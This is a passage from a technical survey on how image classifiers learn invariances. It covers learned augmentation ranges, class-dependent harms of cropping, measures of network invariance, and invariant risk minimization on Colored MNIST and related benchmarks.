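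On CIFAR-10, the method could not learn invariances. To find out why, Schwöbel and colleagues trained the earlier layers with different amounts of random transformation, then varied the amount that the last layer averaged over. When the earlier layers were trained with almost no transformation, accuracy peaked at a very small amount of averaging and then dropped quickly. When the earlier layers and the last layer used the same amount, accuracy did not drop steeply. The last layer can therefore benefit from an invariance only if the earlier layers have already adapted to it, and alternating training keeps them from adapting together. Training all the layers at once would let them adapt together but would bring back the overfitting. LILA avoids both problems by approximating the marginal likelihood for all the layers.

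### Does Augerino need tuning?

Benton and colleagues report that the choice of λ hardly matters. In their rotation tests, values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 gave similar results. Their explanation is that the loss is flat within the correct range, so even a weak reward widens θ to the edge, and that the loss rises steeply beyond the edge, so only an extreme reward would push θ further. They also found that a very large λ could make training unstable on CIFAR-10.

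Immer and colleagues disagree. They trained Augerino on MNIST digits rotated by up to 90 degrees either way, with λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and the range it learned depended on λ. They conclude that λ needs tuning on held-out data, which Augerino was meant to make unnecessary.

The two datasets probably account for much of the disagreement. The tilted pictures of Mario and Iggy leave a gap of 90 degrees between upright and upside-down examples, so the loss stays flat until the rotated copies of the two groups overlap. The digits leave no such gap, because a 6 turned 90 degrees clockwise already looks like a 9 turned 90 degrees counterclockwise, and even a small further rotation produces some 6s that look like 9s. The loss should therefore start to rise at once, but slowly, because most digits don't resemble another digit when rotated, and handwritten 6s and 9s are often distinguishable anyway.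 θ stops where this slope balances the reward, which depends on λ. If so, Augerino is sensitive to λ only when the data lack a clear boundary, as natural images may.

The second objection is that Augerino depends on parameterisation, the choice of number that describes the range. Augerino rewards large values of θ because a large θ means a wide range. If a programmer describes the range by 1/θ instead, rewarding large values narrows the range. The marginal likelihood of a model does not depend on this choice. Immer and colleagues found that LILA learned the correct rotations with either description, whereas Augerino failed with the inverted one. Schwöbel and colleagues found similarly that, on fully rotated digits, their own method learned a range of about 160 degrees in each direction with one description and 155 with the other.

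This problem is easy to avoid for rotation, since everyone knows in which direction the angle increases. It matters more for transformations whose parameters have no obvious meaning, such as those a neural network produces.

The Bayesian methods also need some tuning. Schwöbel and colleagues used held-out data to decide when to switch between the two phases of training. LILA does not use held-out data, but Immer and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of their approximation is hard to verify.

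### Ranges that differ from digit to digit

A single θ for all digits has to be a compromise, because a 0 can turn much further than a 6 without changing its label. Allingham, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations*, learn a separate distribution of transformations for each image, without using labels. Their model treats an image as a prototype, one reference member of its orbit, to which some transformation has been applied. Training has two stages:

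1. A network learns to estimate the transformation that separates an image from its prototype. It practises on images and randomly transformed copies of them, which must lead back to the same prototype.
2. A second network learns how probable each transformation is for a given prototype.

The second stage can use ordinary maximum likelihood because the range here describes the data and does not constrain a classifier. A distribution that is too wide assigns probability to angles that do not occur, which lowers the likelihood.

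The learned distributions varied from digit to digit on MNIST digits with up to 15 degrees of added rotation. The distribution was almost uniform for a round 0, which looks much the same at every angle. It had two strong peaks for a 1, since an upside-down 1 is still a 1. It also had two strong peaks for one 9, but the second peak was much smaller for another 9 that looked less like an upside-down 6.

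The second peak of the 9 shows that these distributions don't indicate whether a rotation changes the label. A 6 and a 9 can share a prototype, so the model may turn one into the other and still produce a typical digit. Allingham and colleagues study distribution symmetry by measuring how common each orientation is within an orbit. Training a digit classifier on their transformed copies would be risky unless someone checked the labels. They instead used the copies to train a model that generates digits, and its performance hardly changed when they removed three quarters of the training data.

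*Self-Supervised Detection of Perfect and Partial Input-Dependent Symmetries* (2023) also predicts a range for each image, using 45 similar images. On altered versions of MNIST, it identified the correct ranges even when they differed between digits.

### Learning the transformation along with the labels

Augerino needs a list of generators, whereas *LieAugmenter* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka) learns them together with the classifier. One part of its loss measures errors on the original images and another measures errors on transformed copies, typically ten per image. A transformation that changes the correct label increases the second part, so training moves the generators away from it. Unlike LieGAN, LieAugmenter does not require the transformed images to be as common as the originals.

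The loss alone has the same weakness as Augerino's loss without the reward. A transformation that does nothing never causes an error, so it scores as well as the full symmetry. *LieAugmenter* adds a penalty for copies that are too similar to the originals, and others that keep the generators simple and distinct.

The best solution of the two main parts provably contains only true symmetries, and it contains all the continuous ones if it has the right number of independent generators. The proof assumes that the label is an exact function of the image and that slightly transformed images still belong to the set of possible inputs. A collection of upright digits violates the second assumption, because turning its most tilted digit a little further gives an image outside the collection. The method also cannot find reflections, since no series of small steps turns an image into its mirror image.

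### Rotations that the experimenters put in

Most of the evidence that these methods find the correct range comes from rotations that the researchers added themselves. This applies to Augerino's three rotation tests, the odd-and-even test of van der Wilk and colleagues, and the rotated datasets of Immer and colleagues. Adding a known rotation gives a target for the learned range, but that target is usually the spread of angles in the data, which need not match the angle at which a label changes. For example, a 4 rotated by 91 degrees is still a 4, even if the dataset only includes rotations of up to 90 degrees.

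Results for rotation are weaker on unaltered data. On ordinary MNIST, van der Wilk and colleagues reduced the error from 2.15% to 2.08% by learning a rotation range. Also learning shifts, stretches and shears reduced it to 1.35%, so most of the benefit came from transformations other than rotation. Schwöbel and colleagues tested scans of lymph nodes, where the diagnosis should not depend on how the slide lies under the microscope. Learning the rotation range gave an accuracy of 81.7%, compared with 80.2% for the same kind of model without rotation. These scans were not entirely unaltered, however, because the researchers had first applied small rotations to offset the blurring that rotation causes.

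Schwöbel and colleagues also trained on subsets of ordinary MNIST and found that the learned rotation range was wider for smaller subsets. The angle at which a 6 becomes a 9 cannot depend on the size of the training set. But a wide range makes better use of each example when there are few of them, and the marginal likelihood reflects this. The learned range is therefore useful for training on a particular dataset, but it is only an indirect estimate of where the labels change. A direct measurement would require people to read ordinary digits at many angles.

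## ImageNet: what varies within a class and what augmentation adds

The photographs in ImageNet vary naturally, unlike the digits, which researchers rotated. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, such as "barn spider" and "wool", and two photographs of the same class can differ in brightness, colour, position, size and much else. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) asked which simple transformations account for these differences and whether trained networks learn to ignore those transformations.

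### Matching photographs of the same class

If a class varies in brightness, then brightening one photograph should often make it more like another photograph of that class. The researchers tested many transformations in this way:

1. Take two photographs, x₁ and x₂, from one class. Use a trained network to turn each into a list of features, and compute the cosine similarity s(x₁, x₂) of the two lists.
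2. Apply a transformation T to x₂ and compute the similarity again.
3. Record the relative change, [s(x₁, Tx₂) − s(x₁, x₂)] / s(x₁, x₂).
4. Average this over 1,000 pairs from the class.

The transformations included geometric changes (rotation, shift, shear and size) and appearance changes (contrast, colour and posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels). Bouchacourt and colleagues used a ResNet18, a small convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers. They trained it without augmentation, because a network that already ignores a transformation would show no change in similarity.

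No single transformation made photographs more alike in every class. The best one overall, posterising, raised average similarity by 0.02%, indistinguishable from zero. Choosing the best transformation for each class raised it by 3.36% on average. Of these best transformations, 78% changed appearance and 22% changed geometry, although the candidates were split about evenly between the two kinds. When only geometric transformations were allowed, leaving the photographs unchanged was best for 64% of classes.

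Picking the best of many transformations for each class produces some gain by chance alone. But chance would not explain why the transformations ranked similarly for related classes. Rotation, for example, ranked first for velvet, wool, handkerchiefs and envelopes, which have no usual way up.

The test can detect only changes that a program can make to a flat picture, so it did not include turning a dog to face the camera. It also uses a network to measure similarity, so it misses differences that the network does not detect. Within these limits, the result describes the distribution of photographs in each class. It provides little information about labels outside the range that the photographs cover.

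### Taking a crop apart

Most networks for ImageNet train with random resized cropping, which picks a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph and stretches it to a standard size. This moves and enlarges whatever the rectangle shows. To find out which effect matters, Bouchacourt and colleagues used an ablation, in which researchers add or remove one component at a time, retrain the network and measure its accuracy. If accuracy rises when they add a transformation, researchers often take this as evidence that the network benefits from being invariant to it.

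| Augmentation during training | Accuracy of ResNet18 |
|---|---|
| None (central crop of fixed size) | 63.5% |
| Central crop of random size | 67.8% |
| Crop of fixed size at a random position | 67.9% |
| Shift by up to 30% | 69.1% |
| Shift by up to 30%, then central crop of random size | 69.3% |
| Random resized crop | 70.1% |

Shifts alone produced 86% of the improvement from random resized cropping. Changes of size added 4.4 points on their own but only 0.2 points when added to shifts, so the benefits of the two transformations evidently largely overlap.

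It is surprising that shifting the training images helps, because the structure of a convolutional network already makes it treat shifted images roughly alike. The main object's position also varies less than its size in the photographs. When Bouchacourt and colleagues used a program to outline the object, its size ranged from 31% to 74% of the image, while its centre usually stayed close to the middle.

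A transformation's effect also depends on how its values are distributed within its range. When crops still ranged from 8% to 100% of the photograph but were mostly small, averaging 16%, accuracy fell to 63.7%, about the same as without augmentation.

### Automated search

*AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) automated the choice of augmentations. The search covered 16 operations, each with 10 strengths and 11 probabilities of being applied. A policy consisted of five pairs of operations, which gives about 2.9 × 10³² possible policies. One network generated a policy, a second was trained with it, and the second's accuracy on held-out images guided the choice of the next policy. The search tried about 15,000 policies per dataset. It took 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet, even though it used only a few thousand images from each.

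The search chose different operations for different datasets, in plausible ways. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it mostly picked colour changes, along with rotation for ImageNet. For photographs of house numbers, it often picked shearing and colour inversion, which it almost never chose for CIFAR-10. Cubuk and colleagues explain that a house number's colour matters less than its contrast with the background, and that the numbers often appear slanted.

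The learned policy for ImageNet raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, from 76.3% to 77.6%. On CIFAR-10, the learned policy reduced the error of one network to 2.6%, compared with 3.9% for standard flips and crops. Policies drawn at random had an average error of 3.1%, but they may have added nothing, because training also included Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, and Cutout without any policy had the same error. Cubuk and colleagues nevertheless take the result as evidence that even random policies help.

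AutoAugment's search had to train thousands of networks to completion, and later methods needed less compute. *Population Based Augmentation* (2019) learns a schedule of operations that changes during training, and RandAugment (Cubuk et al., 2020) uses a smaller search space.

### Colour distortion in contrastive learning

In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), Chen, Kornblith and colleagues studied augmentation in training without labels. Their method, SimCLR, makes two randomly augmented versions of each photograph. It trains a network to give the two versions similar features and to give other photographs different ones. The augmentation therefore determines which differences the network learns to ignore. The researchers then measured the quality of the features by training a simple classifier on them with labels.

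"A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations" tested augmentations singly and in pairs. No single augmentation produced good features, and the best pair was cropping and colour distortion. Two crops of one photograph usually contain similar colours, so a network can match them by colour without recognising any object. Distorting the colours removes this shortcut.

Colour distortion had the opposite effect on networks trained with labels. Increasing its strength eightfold raised SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered the accuracy of the network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. The effect also depended on the length of training. In another comparison with labels, adding colour distortion to cropping changed accuracy as follows:

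| Passes through the training data | Cropping | Cropping and colour distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 76.5% | 75.6% |
| 500 | 76.2% | 76.5% |
| 1,000 | 75.8% | 75.2% |

How long a network trains cannot affect whether a discoloured photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the changes in accuracy must reflect something besides label invariance.

### Augmentation as regularisation

Part of the explanation is that augmentation also regularises, discouraging a network from fitting the quirks of its training examples. Standard regularisers include weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Neither assumes any invariance. Hernández-García and König (2019) compared augmentation with both in *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks*. They found that networks trained with augmentation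 alone adapted more easily to changes in network design and the amount of training data, whereas weight decay and dropout needed retuning.

*How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) separates regularisation from invariance by comparing random mirroring during training with networks whose structure makes them exactly invariant to mirroring. With small and medium training sets, augmentation gave higher accuracy, whereas the invariant networks should have done at least as well if invariance were the only benefit. The invariant networks caught up only as the number of images grew.

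In a second experiment, Geiping and colleagues took one image from each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and made every class consist of rotated copies of its single image. The network had to recognise each image at new angles. The data contained no mirrored or cropped versions, because rotation cannot produce them. Training on such versions still reduced the error, and crops reduced it greatly. An improvement in accuracy is therefore no evidence of distribution symmetry. It is also only weak evidence of label invariance, since the data contained no labelled crops or mirror images to check.

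Geiping and colleagues attribute part of augmentation's benefit to randomness. Because the network sees a different version of each image every time, its training steps remain noisy for longer. Noisy training tends to end at a flat minimum, a setting of the weights where small changes hardly increase the loss, and researchers associate flat minima with better accuracy on new images. Networks trained with random augmentation ended at flatter minima than networks trained on a fixed set of altered copies, all used in every training step.

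The benefit also depends on the amount of data. Geiping and colleagues tested TrivialAug, which applies a randomly chosen operation to each image in addition to flips and crops. With 50,000 real images, it improved accuracy as much as adding about 100,000 more would. This benefit shrank quickly as the dataset grew, while the smaller benefit of mirroring lasted up to about 350,000 images. Replacing every image with a single altered copy lowered accuracy, so TrivialAug helped because its copies were varied, even though each was a poor substitute for a real photograph.

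A loss of accuracy does not disprove label invariance either, because augmentation can remove a useful clue even when every label stays correct, as in the example of upright objects and their weights.

### Classes that lose accuracy

Augmentation can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with increasingly strong random cropping. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

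One possible reason is that a crop preserves some labels better than others. Balestriero and colleagues tested six kinds of trained network on crops of different sizes. On average, accuracy began to fall when a crop kept less than about 30% of the photograph. For some classes, 8% was enough, while for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%. This is a partial invariance whose range differs from class to class, although the study measured it with networks rather than people.

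Weight decay also harmed some classes, and it does not alter the photographs, so loss of the label cannot be the whole explanation. In a statistical test at the 95% level, cropping failed to improve accuracy for 4.5% of the classes and weight decay for 30.3%. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, the figures were 0.1% and 78.8%.

Balestriero and colleagues switched off cropping for the classes it harmed. Accuracy on those classes did not recover, so they concluded that augmenting most classes biases the network on all of them.

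*Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) offers a more specific explanation. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, but it keeps the label "car". The network then learns to call wheels cars, so its accuracy on the class "wheel" falls. Switching off cropping for "wheel" doesn't remove the false labels, because they come from crops of "car" images.

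Kirichenko and colleagues therefore weakened the cropping for the classes that networks wrongly predicted more often as cropping became stronger, such as "car" in this example. They compared this with the other approaches on the 50 classes that strong cropping harmed most:

| Cropping during training | Accuracy on the 50 harmed classes | Accuracy on all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for all classes | 53.9% | 76.8% |
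| Mild for all classes | 59.1% | 74.7% |
| Switched off for harmed classes | 43.0% | 76.1% |
| Weakened for 50 wrongly predicted classes | 56.3% | 76.7% |

The new approach recovered nearly half as much as mild cropping did and barely lowered the average. This result supports the explanation, although the approach leaves part of the harm in place.

Some of the apparent harm came from ImageNet's labeling, which gives each photograph one label even when several would be correct. Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the networks with annotations that list every acceptable label. The number of classes that lost more than four percentage points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11 points. For the 50 classes with the largest losses under the original labels, the average loss shrank from five points to one. Under the new labels, accuracy on "barn spider" was highest with the strongest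 cropping.

They also sorted the confusions behind the largest losses, leaving out animals because their labels are especially unreliable:

| Kind of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct objects | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Objects that appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Nearly identical classes | 16% | "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

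Only the nearly identical classes are purely a labelling problem. A network that predicts "academic gown" for a photograph of a mortarboard alone is wrong, and cropping encourages this mistake by producing pictures of mortarboards labelled "academic gown". A crop of a frying pan or a wok may remove the part that distinguishes the two. Whether cropping preserves the label therefore depends on what other classes exist. A close-up of a wheel would be a harmless example of "car" in a dataset with no class for wheels.

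Other augmentations have similar effects. Kirichenko and colleagues found that RandAugment and colour changes often increased confusion between classes that differ in colour or texture. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines the same question for methods that blend several images. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) uses five datasets to test a way to reduce the differences between classes.

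### Does a trained network reveal the data's invariances?

A more direct approach is to transform photographs and measure how much a trained network's features change. Bouchacourt and colleagues used the score

1 − d(x, Tx)/b,

where d(x, Tx) is the cosine distance between the features of a photograph and its transformed version, and b is the distance for two randomly chosen photographs. A score of 1 means complete invariance. Dividing by b matters because a network that gave all photographs nearly the same features would otherwise seem highly invariant.

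After training, a ResNet18 and a vision transformer were both largely invariant to shifts, the transformer slightly more so. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and has less built-in structure for handling shifts than a convolutional network such as ResNet18, yet it was also more invariant before training. The comparison is uneven, since the transformer was a large model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet and the ResNet18 had 70%, but it gives no sign that invariance to shifts requires a convolutional design.

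Training increased invariance to shifts and changes of appearance, left average invariance to enlargement unchanged, and reduced invariance to rotation and shear. Standard augmentation made little further difference, slightly increasing invariance to shifts and barely affecting invariance to changes in size. The transformations that the networks became more invariant to were also more likely to be among the five that best matched photographs of the same class. Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that invariance comes mainly from the training data.

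That conclusion seems to conflict with the rotated-digit experiment in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, by Perin and Deny. Fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers all did poorly on upright images of a digit they had seen only at other angles. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but spacing the angles more closely did.

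Perin and Deny explain this with a theory of infinitely wide networks. Such a network predicts the label of a new image from the labels of the training images, weighted by a fixed measure of similarity. For an image rotated in equal steps, the similarity between two versions depends only on the angle between them, so the table of similarities is circulant, like the table for the months. Its frequencies give a formula for the error.

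According to the formula, the network succeeds when images at neighbouring angles are similar enough and the classes are different enough. An upright 5 is recognisable if it resembles slightly tilted 5s more than it resembles other digits. Training on 4s at every angle does not help, because in the theory, the network's design alone determines the similarity measure. Training does change the measure in real networks, so the theory is an approximation, but it matched their behaviour on rotated digits.

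The findings on photographs and digits are compatible if networks learn invariances largely one class at a time. Most ImageNet classes appear at many positions and brightness levels, so a network can learn to ignore these differences for each class separately. Perin and Deny removed an orientation from one class but kept it in the others, so a network would have to transfer what it learned from the other classes to recognize that class in the missing orientation.

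This also limits what a network can reveal about invariances in the data. ImageNet contains few upside-down objects, and training on it reduced invariance to rotation, even though an upside-down mug is still a mug. The loss reflects how often each orientation occurs, not whether rotation changes the label. Perin and Deny cite a 2025 study by Ollikka and others in which people recognised objects in unusual poses better than leading image networks and most vision-language models (which process both images and text).

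High invariance can also be uninformative. In *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) rotated images in steps of 45 degrees and measured how far a network's output for each version was from its average output over all versions. Untrained networks with random weights gave more invariant final predictions than networks trained on rotated digits, and even than networks designed to be invariant. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that untrained networks hardly respond to their input. The internal features of the untrained networks were less invariant than those of the trained ones, so the result depends on where in the network one measures invariance.

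How invariant a network appears can also depend on how distance is measured. Networks with built-in rotation invariance were more invariant than networks trained with augmentation when measured by ordinary distance between features, but less invariant when measured by cosine similarity relative to other images. Invariance learned through augmentation carried over only mildly to images unlike the training data.

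Two further experiments by Kvinge and colleagues show that a network's invariances depend on its training history. The first used overhead photographs of ships, which can point in any direction. Networks pretrained on ImageNet tended to be slightly more accurate than networks trained only on the ships, but their features were less invariant to rotation. However, *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* reports that networks with more predictable responses to shifts tend to be more accurate on ImageNet.

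The second experiment compared four residual networks on mirrored photographs. The one trained with SimCLR was clearly the most invariant, because its training explicitly rewards similar features for an image and its mirror image. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure of how far two networks share their invariances. Such comparisons can show the influence of training methods, because if two networks learn from the same photographs and only one acquires an invariance, the photographs alone cannot explain it.

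## Colour and background: telling an invariance from a coincidence

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 photographs of cows, all on grass, and 1,000 of camels, all on sand. A rule based on the animal's shape labels every photograph correctly, and so does a rule based on the background. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a trained network fails to recognise cows on a beach.

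The dataset contains only two of the four combinations of shape and background, so it cannot show whether changing the background preserves the label. Either label could be correct for each of the missing combinations, cows on sand and camels on grass, so four rules fit the data perfectly. The first uses only shape, the second uses only background, the third labels an image "cow" if either feature is typical of cows, and the fourth does so only if both are. The label is invariant to the background only under the first rule. Adding a million photographs of the same two combinations would not rule out any of the four.

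Now suppose that 5% of the cows and 5% of the camels appear on the other background, which gives 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass. The shape rule is still right every time, but the background rule is right only 95% of the time. We can also estimate p("cow" | cow shape, sand) from the 50 cows on sand. If all 50 are labelled "cow", we can be 95% confident that the true probability is at least 94%. To conclude that moving a cow from grass to sand would preserve its label, we must also assume that the cows on sand do not differ from the cows on grass in any other way that affects the label.

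A network may still rely on the background even when the data contain such exceptions. The Waterbirds dataset, used in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), consists of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, with few waterbirds on land and few landbirds on water. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) reports that training to minimise the average error gave 97.3% accuracy on average but 63.2% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The network had fitted every group of training photographs perfectly, so it had probably memorised the exceptions. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), giving more weight to groups with large errors raised accuracy on the rare combinations from 60% to 83%, but this required recording the background of every training photograph.

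### Colored MNIST: a useful colour that does not affect the label

Exceptions settle the question for cows because shape determines the label completely. When it does so only partly, a spurious feature can improve predictions even after the shape is known. Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset called Colored MNIST with this property:

1. Give each handwritten digit a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
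2. Flip this label with a probability of 25% to get the final label.
3. Colour the digit to match the final label (green for 0, red for 1) with a probability that depends on the environment, and give it the other colour otherwise.

An environment is a part of the data collected under its own conditions. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment. The label is counterfactually invariant to colour, because step 3, which sets the colour, does not affect the label from step 2.

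A rule based on shape is wrong only when step 2 flips the label, so it is right 75% of the time everywhere. A rule based on colour is right 85% of the time on average in training but 10% of the time in the test.

Unlike the cows and camels, every combination of shape and colour is common here. We can therefore calculate how likely the label 1 is for a high digit (5 to 9) of either colour. In the first environment, the probability for a red one is

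0.75 × 0.8 / (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 92%.

The same calculation gives the other values:

| | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the shape rule | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy of the colour rule | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Probability of label 1 for a high digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Probability of label 1 for a red high digit | 92% | 96% | 25% |
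| Probability of label 1 for a green high digit | 43% | 25% | 96% |

Within each environment, digits of the same shape but different colours have different labels on average. The comparison that worked for cows would therefore wrongly suggest that recolouring a digit can change its label, and more data from the same environment would make this wrong answer more precise. Comparing the two training environments shows that colour is spurious, because the probabilities that take colour into account differ between them, while the probability based on shape alone stays at 75%.

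### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), searches for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. It treats a network as two parts, a representation that turns each image into features and a classifier that predicts the label from those features. In its ideal form, it works as follows:

1. Keep the examples from different environments apart.
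2. For each possible representation, find the best classifier in each environment.
3. Accept the representation only if a single classifier is best in all of them.
4. Among the accepted representations, choose the one with the lowest total error.

A representation that keeps only colour fails at step 3, because the best classifier is 80% confident in one environment and 90% in the other. Keeping both colour and shape also fails, because the best prediction for a green high digit differs between the two environments. Keeping only shape passes. Discarding everything also passes step 3, because a coin toss is equally accurate in both environments, but step 4 rules it out.

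The first step is to keep data from different sources separate, although the common practice is to shuffle it. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the makers of MNIST shuffled digits from different groups of writers, and so destroyed the information about which features were stable from one writer to the next.

The ideal search is too hard in practice, because testing each representation means solving a separate optimisation problem in every environment. The practical version has the network output a single number Φ(x), multiplies it by a factor w, and adds a penalty if moving w away from 1 would reduce the error in any environment. It minimises

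Σ [R(Φ) + λ (dR(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²],

where the sum runs over the training environments, R is the average error in one environment and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose labels, colours and shapes are coded as −1 or 1, and R is half the average squared error. If the network outputs a times the colour, the derivative of R at w = 1 is a(a − m), where m is the average product of colour and label. Since m is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, only a = 0 makes the penalty zero in both. If the network uses shape instead, m is 0.5 in both environments, so a = 0.5 also makes the penalty zero.

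The experiment gave these accuracies:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Plain training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Plain training did much worse than chance in the test environment. IRM came within about eight points of the best possible result without any information that colour was the feature to ignore, although it required each training image to be labelled with its environment.

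### Too few environments

Two environments were enough because Colored MNIST has only one spurious feature. Suppose each digit also has a border that matches the label 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second, the reverse of the rates for colour. A representation could count how many of these two features indicate the label 1. In both environments, the probability that the label is 1 is 97% when both features indicate it and 50% when only one does. The count therefore passes IRM's test, and its accuracy is 85%, compared with 75% for shape. If both features match the label only 10% of the time in the test environment, the count's accuracy falls to 10%.

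*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a general version of this for a model in which the features are normally distributed and combine linearly. Ideal IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training environments than spurious features. Otherwise its solution relies on spurious features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training error than the right one. Real photographs probably contain far more spurious features than any dataset has environments.

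The result for non-linear networks is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the right one on the training environments and nearly satisfies the practical version of IRM. In environments that differ enough from these, it behaves like a network trained in the ordinary way on almost every example, and its accuracy is close to zero if the spurious correlations reverse. They do not show that training will find this predictor.

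The practical version of IRM can fail even when the ideal version succeeds. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, so that they could calculate each method's solution exactly. They lowered the rate of flipped labels to 10% and let the colour match the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In the test, where the colour matched the label 10% of the time, the squared error was 0.18 for ideal IRM, 0.28 for plain training and 0.38 for the practical version. The practical version penalises a network only when rescaling its output would reduce its error in a training environment, so a network can avoid the penalty and still use colour.

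More environments help only if they differ in the right ways. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives a simulated example in which two environments are not enough to determine whether one or both of two features have a stable relation to the label, but three are. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) likewise finds that recovery is statistically impossible when the environments are too alike. Even with suitable environments, several sets of features can pass the test. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that the label's direct causes form the smallest invariant set, and that adding other features keeps the set invariant as long as none of the added features is an effect of the label.

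### Plain training as a competitor

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared plain training with IRM and seven other methods on seven image datasets, each divided into environments. They trained 45,900 networks and tested each on an environment left out of its training. No method beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average. Their plain training used a large network and, except on digits, strong augmentation, which may already have removed some spurious features.

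On Colored MNIST, the result depended on how they chose settings such as λ. Each environment served in turn as the test environment. The accuracies below are averages over these tests and over three repetitions of the whole experiment:

| Data used to choose the settings | Plain training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

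Held-out images from the training environments contain the same spurious correlation as the training images, so choosing settings by accuracy on them favours networks that use colour. Using images from the test environment would avoid this, but they are unavailable in a real application. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that every method assumes some form of invariance between environments, and that this assumption cannot be tested in advance.

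### Why the environments cannot be inferred from the pooled data

Most datasets do not record environments, so some methods try to infer them from the images and labels. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their example uses two processes:

- Shape partly determines the label, which matches it 75% of the time. Colour then matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. This is Colored MNIST.
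- Colour partly determines the label, which matches it 85% of the time. Shape then matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

If we pool equal numbers of images from the two environments, both processes give the same frequencies. For example, shape, colour and label all match in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of cases. But recolouring a digit before it receives its label can change the label only in the second process. Lin and colleagues prove that a similar alternative process exists for any pooled data in which the spurious features are correlated with the label.

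They tested several methods on images made by both processes. EIIL, one of the methods that infer environments, first trains a plain network and then divides the data so as to expose the features that this network uses:

| Method | Test accuracy when shape is invariant | Test accuracy when colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, inferred environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
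| IRM, true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

The plain network relies mostly on colour in both cases, because colour is the better predictor in training. EIIL therefore treats colour as spurious, which is correct in the first case and wrong in the second. Lin and colleagues propose using extra information, such as the time or place of each photograph, to divide the data into environments. Their method searches for the division that makes unstable features most visible, but this works only if the extra information is related to the differences between environments in the right way.

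### Swapped backgrounds

Researchers who can edit the background do not need environments, but they have to assume that the edited image keeps its label and that a loss of accuracy comes from the new background, not from unrealistic editing.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dogs and vehicles, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They compared backgrounds from the same class with backgrounds from random classes to separate the effect of the background from that of the pasting. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of the objects on same-class backgrounds and 76.3% of those on random backgrounds. Only the six-point drop from same-class to random backgrounds measures reliance on the background's class. That drop was 8 to 14 points for the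 other ImageNet networks. Without the same-class control, comparing the original photographs with the random backgrounds would have suggested an effect of 20 points for the ResNet-50.

These figures are averages over randomly chosen backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading backgrounds, and for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made the network label the image with the background's class. Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered it on ordinary photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

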